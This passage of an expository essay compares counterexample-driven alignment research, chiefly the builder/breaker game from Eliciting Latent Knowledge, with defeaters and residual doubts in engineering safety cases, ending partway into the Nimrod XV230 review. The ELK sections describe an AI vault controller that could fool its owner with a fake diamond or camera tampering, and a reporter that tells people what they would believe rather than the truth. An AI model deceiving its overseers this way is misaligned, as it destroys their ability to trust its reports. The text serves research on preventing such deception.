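# Counterexamples to AI alignment proposals compared with defeaters in safety assurance

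## How alignment researchers and safety engineers challenge an argument

Alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that do what people intend, while safety engineers work in a much older field that studies how to keep aircraft, reactors and medical devices from hurting anyone. Both test an argument by attacking it, but they disagree about what should follow when an attack succeeds. In one tradition of alignment research, researchers reject a proposed training method if they find a single possible situation, however improbable, in which it gives a clearly bad result. A safety engineer who thinks of an improbable way for a system to fail records it as a reason for doubt and estimates the risk. The system may still go into service if the people responsible judge that risk small enough and accept it openly.

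### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the car industry, health care and high-rise building have since adopted them. AI companies have started working on them more recently. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and said it was still working towards full safety cases.

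*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, compares an assurance case to a court case. In court, a lawyer uses an argument to try to persuade the jury that evidence, such as fingerprints or DNA, supports the charge. In engineering, the evidence might be test results or design review findings, and a claim, such as that the system is safe, takes the place of the charge.

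That claim sits at the top of their simplest diagram. Below it are two narrower claims, that the engineers have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B, each with its evidence beneath it. Each line between the boxes stands for an inference, which relies on a general rule that such diagrams usually leave out. Here the rule is something like "if all hazards are gone, the system is safe". Stephen Toulmin, the philosopher who wrote *The Uses of Argument* (1958), called such a rule a warrant. It needs its own defense, because even excellent evidence about A and B doesn't show that there is no hazard C.

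Reasoning of this sort is defeasible, which means the evidence makes the conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, and new information can force people to withdraw the conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues write the pattern as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence and C is the claim. The exceptions after "unless" are defeaters, and the list ends in dots because nobody ever has all of them.

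### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters comes from the philosopher John Pollock, whose chapter *Defeasible Reasoning* (2008) explains it with swans. Someone sees a number of swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then a black swan turns up in Australia. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false. The premises remain true, because the swans in the original sample were all white.

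Suppose that nobody has seen a black swan, but an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white. Simon, who is generally reliable, replies that Herbert is incompetent. This is a reason to stop relying on Herbert's report, but it is not a reason to think that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by luck. Nor does Simon deny that Herbert made the report. Pollock calls Simon's objection an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that a conclusion does not follow from its support, whether or not the conclusion is true.

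Undermining defeaters attack the evidence or the premises. Goodenough and colleagues credit this category to Henry Prakken, who works on formal theories of argument, and use an example adapted from Toulmin to distinguish it from Pollock's two categories, rebutting and undercutting. In the example, Harry is said to be a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. The defeater is rebutting if Harry has renounced his citizenship, because the claim is then false. It is undercutting if both his parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, because birth there was then not enough to make him British, though he may have acquired citizenship some other way. It is undermining if Harry was born in London, because the premise is then false and the argument fails, even though its conclusion may well be correct.

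Pollock and the engineers define "rebutting defeater" slightly differently. For Pollock, it is any reason to deny the conclusion, even one that might be wrong, such as Herbert's say-so. Goodenough and colleagues reserve the term for conditions under which the claim is definitely false. A follow-up by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, *Eliminative Induction* (2013), describes a rebutting defeater as a counterexample to a claim, which is also the word alignment researchers use.

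### One test and four blocks

To show how an engineer would use these categories, Goodenough and colleagues take a program small enough to list every doubt about it. The program has four basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions with one way in and one way out. They consider only "egregious" errors, which make the program fail every time the faulty statement runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4, skips block 3, and succeeds. How confident should an engineer then be that no block contains an egregious error?

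That claim can be false in four ways, one for each block, so it has four rebutting defeaters. Because an egregious error appears on every run, one successful pass through a block eliminates that block's defeater. The test eliminates three of the four defeaters and gives no information about block 3.

The evidence is a report that a test ran three particular blocks and passed. The method for deciding whether the test passed may be faulty, the result may belong to an earlier version of the program, or the tool that logs which blocks ran may have logged the wrong ones. Any of these undermining defeaters would leave the claim without support, even if the program were flawless. In the worked example, nobody has yet dealt with any of them.

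The inference from evidence to claim relies on the rule that if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error. This rule follows logically from the definition, so a short proof removes any undercutting doubt. The next inference, from "no block contains an egregious error" to "the program contains no egregious error", is less secure because it requires a complete list of blocks. The analyst could have missed a block that contains an error, and that possibility is an undercutting defeater for the claim about the program.

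For the claim about the blocks, the tally after one test looks like this:

| Kind of defeater | Reasons for doubt | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | An egregious error in block 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Undercutting | The rule from successful runs to error-free blocks might not hold | 1 of 1 |
| Undermining | Wrong verdict on the test; wrong version of the program; wrong log of blocks | 0 of 3 |
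| All | | 4 of 8 |

Goodenough and colleagues write the score for the rebutting defeaters as 3/4 and warn against reading it as 75 per cent. The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who developed Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people find reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. The lower number is how many doubts people have identified, and the upper number is how many they have eliminated. A score of 0/4 means only that nobody has eliminated any of the four doubts, whereas a probability of zero means that something is impossible. A score of 2/4 can't be reduced to 1/2, because a claim with two open doubts is in a different position from a claim with one. By 2013 Goodenough and colleagues had replaced the slash with a vertical bar, writing 3|4 to be read as "three out of four", and explicitly warned that "it is not a fraction".

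Suppose each block has one chance in a thousand of containing an egregious error. Before any test, the probability that all four are clean is 0.999 to the fourth power, or about 0.996. After the test, only block 3 is in question, and the probability is 0.999. The test barely raises the probability, but it raises the count from 0/4 to 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it explains why the test should make anyone more confident. That seems right, but a manager deciding whether to release the program would surely want to know about the 0.996. Goodenough and colleagues partly concede this. For a top-level claim such as "the system is safe", they would write the probability into the claim, as in "safe with 99.99% probability", and then count the doubts about that.

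The count also depends on how the engineer sets up the argument. This program has two paths from start to finish. If the engineer argues path by path instead of block by block, there are two rebutting defeaters, the same test eliminates one of them, and the score is 1/2. The score changes even though the program and the test are the same and exactly one doubt is open in both versions. Scores from different arguments are therefore not comparable, and what matters in practice is which doubts are left.

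### Where likelihood comes in

Every defeater in the count has the same weight, however unlikely it is. Goodenough and colleagues noticed this and left it for later work. The engineers are less strict than the alignment researchers because they consider likelihood at other points in the argument. If they relied on the count alone, they would be almost as strict.

Goodenough and colleagues use the keypad of a medical device to show what an engineer has to do to eliminate a defeater. The claim is that the keypad's design does not lead people to enter wrong values. It could be doubted because a user might press two keys at once, a marking might mean different things to different users, or a single press might register twice. For the first doubt, the engineer has to show that the likelihood of pressing two keys is "acceptably low", not that it cannot happen. Engineers also use likelihood, or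 something close to it, to decide when to stop looking for doubts. They could go on forever raising doubts about the evidence and about the answers to those doubts, but in practice they stop when no further doubt seems credible.

Safety engineers also have several ways of responding when a doubt turns out to be justified. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, for example, the 2012 report gives two options, repairing the system or narrowing the claim to "works reliably as long as nobody uses it below freezing". In the slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) adds the options of showing that the reported failure was not a failure and of accepting reduced confidence.

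Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking assurance cases. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain how a defeater affects the rest of the argument. Anyone who doubts part of the case attaches the doubt to that part as a defeater. Until someone has investigated it, every claim that depends on that part, up to the top-level claim, counts as unsupported, though not as false, and the case is incomplete. If the investigation refutes the defeater, it stays on file as a comment for later readers with the same doubt. If the investigation confirms it, the engineers must change the argument and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and explicitly accept it as a residual risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise treats open defeaters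 in a safety case for advanced AI as places where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as signs that it will fail.

All this depends heavily on human judgement about which doubts are credible and which risks are small, and engineers do not always record those judgements. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that documentation of defeaters is mostly ad hoc, with the reasons for taking a doubt seriously or dismissing it often left implicit. This suggests that reviewers often cannot look up why someone let an unlikely doubt stand. In one example, the claim that a small drone can safely fly in current wind conditions holds "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". The researchers propose a standard card for each defeater, on which the engineer would record its severity and likelihood, the grounds for any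 dismissal, and the risk that remains after mitigation.

### The diamond and the camera

The best-known statement of the alignment researchers' strict standard is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. It begins with a toy scenario in which someone keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop even very sophisticated burglars. The controls are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The owner watches the room through a camera.

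The core of the system is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good.

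This loop refers only to pictures of the diamond, not to the diamond itself. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal and a plan that replaces it with a convincing fake can produce identical footage, which gives the system no basis for choosing the honest plan. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras would be sensible, but they do not want to rely on it, because a clever enough plan might get round any number of sensors. They would also rather not have an AI system that keeps searching for ways to fool its owner.

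If a thief tampers with the camera and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond, its internal computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say that the model "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the model to report such facts when asked. The reporter is an extra output attached to the predictor that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

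The obvious way to train a reporter is to use easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault, so that any tampering is crude and people can be sure of the right answers. Researchers would train the reporter on those answers and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in cases that people can't judge.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test this idea, and every later one, with a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where the proposal fails. One researcher can play both parts. A round has five steps, which go as follows for the easy-cases strategy.

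1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. In this one the predictor and the human judges both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, but their networks differ. The human network might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space.
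3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world. It is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones and so answers from what the model knows.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. It is the human simulator, which answers what a person watching the footage would believe.
5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's story does not hold up, by asking for more detail, by finding a contradiction in it, or by arguing that training would lead to the good reporter after all.

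The breaker wins this round because both reporters answer every training question correctly and the builder has no argument that training would pick the honest one. The builder must now propose a new strategy. If the builder had won, the breaker would have had to find a new test case. Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end with either a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case so hard to overcome that it casts doubt on whether the problem has a solution.

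In the builder's next proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong and training corrects it. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer patient enough to check all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes the new training but still fails when the AI system finds an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

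To win a round, the breaker must show that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew better. The model understands the question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. For the answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question usually has to concern something concrete and the case has to be a central one. For example, a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it has clearly stolen it. The breaker may not use a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because that case is harder to classify. The clearest sign that the model knows better is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen. A SmartVault meets all three conditions if it predicts that the camera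 will show a diamond because it is about to install a replica, but answers that the real diamond is still in the room.

These conditions make the breaker's job harder, because a vague worry or a borderline case is not enough to win. Both players may leave out details to save time, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, but they should always be able to fill them in on request. If a counterexample can't be made precise, Christiano and colleagues take that as a sign that they have been careless.

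The breaker does not have to show that the scenario is likely. Christiano and colleagues agree that no real neural network will reason by tidy inference in one large Bayes net. But the test case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so the strategy has to work in it, "regardless of how likely that is". In a note they say they are open to "weird" counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay on the method, states the rule for worst-case work more bluntly, allowing any counterexample, no matter how improbable. Christiano and colleagues do not rely on this rule alone. They also expect a realistic, messy predictor to do something like Bayes-net inference among other things, and they would find it strange if a strategy worked on the messy predictor and failed on the simple one.

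So in step 5, the builder cannot show that a scenario is implausible just by pointing out that it is rare. Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* gives an example of an argument that did work. He had challenged a proposal of the time with a story about an AI system that predicts its camera footage by simulating the world at the level of atoms. He dropped the story because it was impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so the simulation would also have to include that computer in full detail. But a more modest version of the story, in which the system's concepts are merely lower-level than human ones, raised the same difficulty without the contradiction.

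### What the attack is aimed at

Goodenough and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues mean different things by "counterexample". For Goodenough and colleagues, a counterexample to "the markings on this keypad are unambiguous" is a marking on this keypad that somebody could misread. For Christiano and colleagues, the breaker's counterexample is a reporter that nobody has trained, attached to a predictor that nobody has built. It challenges a training strategy for future systems. That strategy is supposed to work however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn, because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards.

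An assurance case is an argument about one system, for one particular use in one operating environment, according to the definition that Feakins and colleagues quote from the safety literature. They add that a proper case follows the system from the start of development until its retirement, and they criticise much of the recent work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. On their view, engineers too should be arguing about a system before it exists, but it is still a particular system, and its designers can say what it is for and where people will use it.

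This affects what each side can do after losing an argument. The engineer whose device fails in the cold can add "not below freezing" to the claim and give the user a thermometer. The builder has much less room to add exceptions. When a failure story contradicts something Christiano knows, he allows himself to add an explicit assumption about the world and discard stories that violate it. But a builder who promised honest answers from every predictor except those that reason with an unfamiliar Bayes net would have conceded the round, because nobody can say today how future predictors will reason, and there is no way to check.

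## A system designed to survive two faults

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, consider a system designed to keep working after two faults. Its designers have good reasons, including past experience, to expect no more than two on any mission. A third fault is still possible, though, and the system isn't designed to survive it. Designing it to survive three would leave the same doubt about a fourth.

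Bloomfield and Rushby use the example to explain how Assurance 2.0 treats doubts that engineers cannot eliminate. They want a finished case to be "indefeasible", a term from the theory of knowledge. It means that people have examined the doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision to use the system. Bloomfield and Rushby think the two-fault system can meet this standard even though some doubt remains, because they require engineers to know about each doubt and make a conscious decision about it, not to eliminate every one.

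### Where the doubt enters the argument

In most assurance cases, the narrower claims only need to strongly suggest the broader one. Assurance 2.0 requires them to entail it, so the broader claim must be true if all the narrower ones are. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, argues that any weaker link leaves room for a defeater.

Engineers usually close such gaps by adding a side-claim, which states the condition under which a step in the argument works. Suppose they claim that the system is safe whatever faults occur, and divide this into three narrower claims: that it is safe with no faults, with one fault and with two. The side-claim would be that there are no other cases. If all four statements are true, the broad claim follows. The possibility of a third fault is a reason to doubt the side-claim.

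Bloomfield and Rushby see two ways to record this doubt. Engineers could add an assumption that no more than two faults will occur, and give it a probability that is used in the overall estimate of confidence. Or they could attach a defeater to the step that divides the claim, stating that the step leaves something out. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because adding one acknowledges the concern more openly.

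### True, false and unsupported

Every claim in Assurance 2.0 has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that nobody has established the claim, perhaps because evidence is missing or because a doubt is still open. A defeater makes a claim of its own ("this step leaves out a third fault"), so it has one of these values too. Bloomfield and colleagues give rules for how it affects the claim it challenges:

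| What people have done about the defeater | Value of the defeater | Value of the challenged claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, or not enough | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Shown that it is right | True | Unsupported |
| Shown that it is wrong | False | Same as without the defeater |
| Accepted it as a residual doubt | Treated as false | Same as without the defeater |

A defeater can be true without making the claim it challenges false. Showing that a third fault could occur does not show that the system is unsafe, since the system might survive the fault by luck. The defeater only removes the reason for believing the claim. The one exception is the exact defeater, which is the negation of the claim it challenges, so if it is true, the claim is false. For example, "the system is not safe" is an exact defeater of "the system is safe."

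A broad claim further up the argument is true if all the narrower claims and the side-claim beneath it are true. If any of them is unsupported or false, the broad claim is unsupported but not shown to be false, because "if A then B" does not imply "if not A then not B". For example, engineers might discover that the system fails with two faults, yet it might never have two in its whole life.

An open doubt therefore spreads up to the top of the case, but claims elsewhere keep their values. "The system is safe with one fault" can still be true while the engineers argue about a third fault, which helps them see which part of the case needs work.

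### Refuting the doubt, changing something or accepting it

The engineers can try to refute the defeater, usually by attaching a further defeater to it or to the argument behind it. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed light. The electrician argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine. Someone objects that any of the three might be fine now but fail soon. The electrician has evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers the objection for the bulb. But nobody has yet addressed how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the objection stays open and the claim about the light stays unsupported. To refute the doubt about a third fault, the engineers would have to show that a third fault cannot occur or that the system would survive it, and for most systems they can do neither.

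They can also change the system, for example by adding a spare part or a monitor that detects a dangerous condition while the system is running and prevents it from causing harm. Or they can change the argument, such as by narrowing the claim to "safe with at most two faults".

For a defeater that engineers cannot eliminate, the 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues allows only changes of this kind, to the system or to the claim. Goodenough and colleagues knew that Hawkins and colleagues had proposed in 2011 that engineers argue separately for confidence in a safety case, partly by showing that the remaining gaps are acceptable. But the top claim in their own confidence arguments is that all the defeaters have been eliminated, so an open doubt remains in the count of defeaters.

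Assurance 2.0 officially allows the engineers to accept the third fault, mark it as a residual doubt, and leave the system as it is.

### Why accepting a doubt is different from ignoring it

People sometimes say that safety engineers may ignore unlikely doubts, and this summary has some basis. Bloomfield and Rushby write that they "ignore residual doubts" when they check whether an argument is sound. As the last row of the table shows, they treat an accepted defeater as if somebody had refuted it. Once the engineers accept the doubt about a third fault, "the system is safe" can become true again, although nobody has shown that a third fault won't happen.

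But engineers must justify leaving residual doubts out of the logic, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. For each doubt, the engineers must consider how likely they are to be wrong in treating it as residual, combine that with the worst possible consequences, and show that the resulting risk is below a threshold. A low likelihood is not enough, because if a third fault would bring down an airliner, the risk might be too high even though the fault is very rare. The engineers could accept a third fault that only switched off the reading lights, even if it happened every week.

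The decision must also be recorded. Gohar and colleagues, who proposed the standard card for defeaters, want it to include the assumptions behind each judgement, so that reviewers can reopen the question when circumstances change. For the two-fault system, one assumption would be that future missions will resemble past ones. If the operator starts flying missions twice as long, the old fault record is a weaker guide, and someone should look at the doubt again. Gohar and colleagues also warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more thorough than it is, so a long list of dismissed doubts is not in itself a good sign.

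One criticism of the indefeasibility standard is that reviewers could use it to raise endless far-fetched objections. Rushby replies that these become easier to dismiss as a case nears completion, because the engineers can show from the record that they have already dealt with the objection, that it does not affect the argument, or that something else defeats it.

AI safety researchers have adopted the same approach. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose recording as residual doubts any defeaters that developers cannot readily address. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers of safety-critical systems check that someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk of every remaining defeater. This differs from leaving a hazard open without deciding to accept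 its risk, as people had done before a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006.

### How much history is enough

Past experience is part of the case for accepting the doubt about a third fault, but it provides limited evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and people know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of running that long again without failing. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

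Regulators do certify aircraft, so they must be relying on something else. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they rely on the confidence people already have in the system because of how engineers designed and checked it. If people are 95 per cent confident, for example, that the system has no critical faults, a period without failures makes it likely that a period ten times as long will also pass without one.

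Something similar presumably holds for third faults. A clean record would be weak evidence that they are extremely rare unless engineers also have a reason to expect this from the design, usually that the parts fail independently. Suppose a system has five sensors, each with one chance in 10,000 of failing on a given flight. If they fail independently, the chance of losing three or more on one flight is about one in 100 billion. But if one flight in ten million runs into ice that blocks all five sensors, the chance is about ten thousand times higher. A few years of records could easily contain no such flight. Engineers who accept the doubt should therefore be able to explain why three parts won't fail for the same reason.

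### Adding up the doubts

An assurance case usually has many residual doubts, and together they might be serious even if each one is small. Bloomfield and Rushby derive an upper limit on the probability that a claim is false despite the argument for it:

P(claim false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

If the claim is false, something in the argument must have gone wrong, because the claim would have to be true if every step entailed its conclusion, the steps fitted together, and everything the argument relied on were true. Software can check that the steps fit together, which leaves three possibilities: a step has a gap, the evidence is misleading, or a piece of reasoning does not hold for this system. The probability that at least one of these is the case is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so that sum is the limit on the probability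 that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same limit by a longer route, repeatedly splitting the probability into cases and replacing inconvenient factors with 1, the largest value a probability can have.

A deductiveness doubt is a doubt about whether a step in the argument leaves something out. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the engineers have argued about the cases of zero, one and two faults, but not about the case of a third.

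Evidential doubts concern the evidence, such as the results of static analysis. Engineers often use this method, in which a tool examines a program's code without running it. The tool may raise alarms about possible bugs that it cannot confirm or rule out. Human reviewers then dismiss the alarms they think are false, but reviewers make mistakes. To allow for this, the engineers could slightly lower their confidence in each claim that depends on such a review, but then nobody might notice the combined effect of these reductions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore see merit in recording the general concern about reviewer error as a residual doubt.

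Interior doubts concern the reasoning between the evidence and the top claim. The engineers may accept that a step is logically valid but be unsure whether it applies to their system.

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.0005. They add up to 0.0035, so the claim has at least a 99.65 per cent chance of being true. The real chance may be higher, because a doubt can be justified while the claim is still true, as when a third fault occurs and the system happens to survive. But the calculation covers only doubts that people have identified, so it leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues have tried similar arithmetic on part of a safety case for AI.

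### A doubt that engineers may not accept

Bloomfield and Rushby make an exception for some interior doubts. If the written justification for a step is merely unconvincing, the engineers should write a better one, though in some circumstances they may accept the doubt as residual. If they suspect that the step is wrong, they must investigate and eliminate the doubt rather than accept it, because the consequences could be serious if the suspicion were correct.

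Rushby's example of a wrong step is to conclude that an aircraft is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. The conclusion doesn't follow, because safety also depends on how the parts work together. By contrast, if a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds and its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, it does follow that the system will respond in time, given a suitable assumption about the mechanism that connects the parts. An engineer who suspects that a safety argument has the same flaw as the aircraft example can't dismiss the suspicion by giving it a probability of one in a million.

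Rushby makes a related distinction between two kinds of weakness in evidence. Tests never cover everything, but engineers can manage this weakness, which he calls "graduated" defeat, by testing more or adding another kind of analysis. But if they tested a different version of the software from the one in use, the results are worthless, and more tests of that version won't help. He calls this "noetic" defeat and would require engineers to eliminate it.

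Under the exception, safety engineers act much like the breaker, who also won't accept a flawed argument just because the flaw is unlikely to matter. But the exception's boundary is not very clear. A third fault also shows that a step does not entail its conclusion, yet Bloomfield and Rushby allow engineers to accept it. The difference seems to be that the engineers know what the step leaves out, so they can estimate how often it will happen and what it will do. When they suspect that a step is wrong but can't say how, they have nothing to estimate, so on this reading they may not accept the gap.

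### Ten doubts but not a hundred

Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining doubts by risk, which they define as likelihood multiplied by consequences. A doubt is significant if its risk is above the threshold, in which case it does not qualify as residual and the engineers have to eliminate it or reduce its risk. A doubt is minor if its risk is below the threshold but many such doubts could exceed the threshold together. Doubts are negligible if even a large number of them together would stay below it, as might be the case for a static analysis tool's warnings about programming style.

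Engineers have to count the minor doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby say that 10 might be acceptable, "but not 100". They do not give risk figures, but invented ones show how this could work. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per hour, and reviewers have dismissed a number of alarms about possible bugs. Each dismissed alarm might conceal a real bug that would cause an accident once in a billion hours and kill five people. The risk from each alarm is then 10⁻⁹ × 5, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths per hour.

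| Dismissed alarms | Total risk (expected deaths per hour) | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | One twentieth |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Half |
| 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Five times as high |

The engineers could accept the total with ten alarms but not with a hundred, even though no single alarm is any worse. They would have to reduce the number of alarms, for example by using a tool that can resolve more of them automatically or by checking the code another way.

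Bloomfield and Rushby call a class of minor doubts manageable if the engineers keep the number and combined severity of those doubts below the threshold. A complete case may contain only negligible and manageable doubts. Their two-page summary of the method, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), is stricter and requires engineers to eliminate all but the negligible risks. The longer papers are probably the better guide, since the summary is meant only as a memory aid.

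The weak point is the source of the numbers. Engineers can often estimate how many sensors might fail and what would happen if they did. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the consequences of bugs that reviewers have missed seem very hard to work out, and that the best option may be to collect statistics on how often reviewers make mistakes. For now, they suggest that experts set the threshold and assess the risks as well as they can. In the table, a tenfold error in the risk of each alarm would reverse the verdict on ten alarms.

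### The third fault as a counterexample

If the builder claims that the two-fault system is safe under any faults, the breaker describes a mission on which three parts fail and the system crashes. The story is consistent and physically possible, so the builder loses, even if such a mission would happen only once in a thousand years. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the breaker has established an exact defeater, because a single unsafe case makes the claim false, not merely unsupported.

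If the builder claims only that the system is safe under at most two faults, the same story is not a counterexample, because it involves three faults. The breaker has to find a mission on which one or two faults cause a crash, perhaps because the second fault disables the part that was supposed to detect the first. Such a mission would refute the narrower claim, however rare it was. A safety engineer who found the same pair of faults might fix the problem, but could also accept it if the risk was small enough.

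The limit also has a drawback. People who fly in an aircraft want it to be safe on their flight, and showing that it is safe under at most two faults does not establish this. Someone still has to argue that no flight will have more than two. Rushby points out that an assumption is logically no different from any other claim that a step depends on. The assumption must be true for the argument to support a conclusion about real flights. Assuming at most two faults therefore moves the doubt about a third from the claim about the system to a claim about the world. A breaker could attack that claim with any possible third fault, while an engineer would ask how likely one is.

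Barrett and colleagues describe a similar choice for AI developers. A developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, but this would be hard to support with much confidence. A weaker claim, that the probability of damage above a certain amount is no more than some percentage, is easier to support but offers users less.

It is also hard to know whether the list of assumptions is complete. Rushby discusses the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature. This is true only if the bar is not encased in something rigid, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on indefinitely. Some philosophers conclude that such laws can never be more than probable. Rushby thinks engineers can treat the problem as they treat hazards, by claiming explicitly that their list is sufficient and supporting that claim with evidence, such as how they compiled the list and how well that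 method has worked before. This would not satisfy a breaker, who needs only one missing assumption and does not have to show that anyone was careless to overlook it.

The effect of missing support also depends on what is being claimed. Bloomfield and colleagues note that if the top claim is "the system is safe", a lack of support means the engineers have more work to do, whereas if it is "this argument establishes that the system is safe", a lack of support makes the claim effectively false. The builder's claim in the alignment game is much like the second. The builder offers a reason to trust a training strategy in every admissible case, so one case that the reasoning does not cover is enough to defeat the argument, even if the strategy would have worked on every model anyone ever trained.

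## The Nimrod safety case

In the two-fault example, the engineers know which doubt they are accepting and have good reasons to think the risk is small. The people who approved the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, seem to have thought they were in a similar position. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to look into the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

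### Fuel and a hot pipe

The fire started in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment that should have contained no fuel. A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried hot air from the engines through this bay. In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blames three design decisions made over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. Because of the air-conditioning unit, the duct was hot throughout a flight, not only when the crew started the engines.

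Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but he was less sure how the fuel got there. He thought it most likely that a tank further forward overflowed through its blow-off valve while XV230 was refuelling in the air, and that the fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the bay. The next most likely source was a leaking coupling between fuel pipes in the bay.

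If the tank did overflow, the fire could have started without any part of the aircraft failing. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, the British regulator, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the crew flew the aircraft correctly. The manual repeats the review's finding that it is "at least as likely as not" that no technical failure caused the fire. An engineer who divided the safety argument into no faults, one fault and two faults would have had to put this accident under "no faults".

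### How the safety case was compiled

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, so that engineers would find potentially catastrophic hazards before an accident happened. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

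When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". For many of them it had written only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained in this state, and gave the impression at the handover meetings that the job was finished. But the customer could have found out by reading the reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them.

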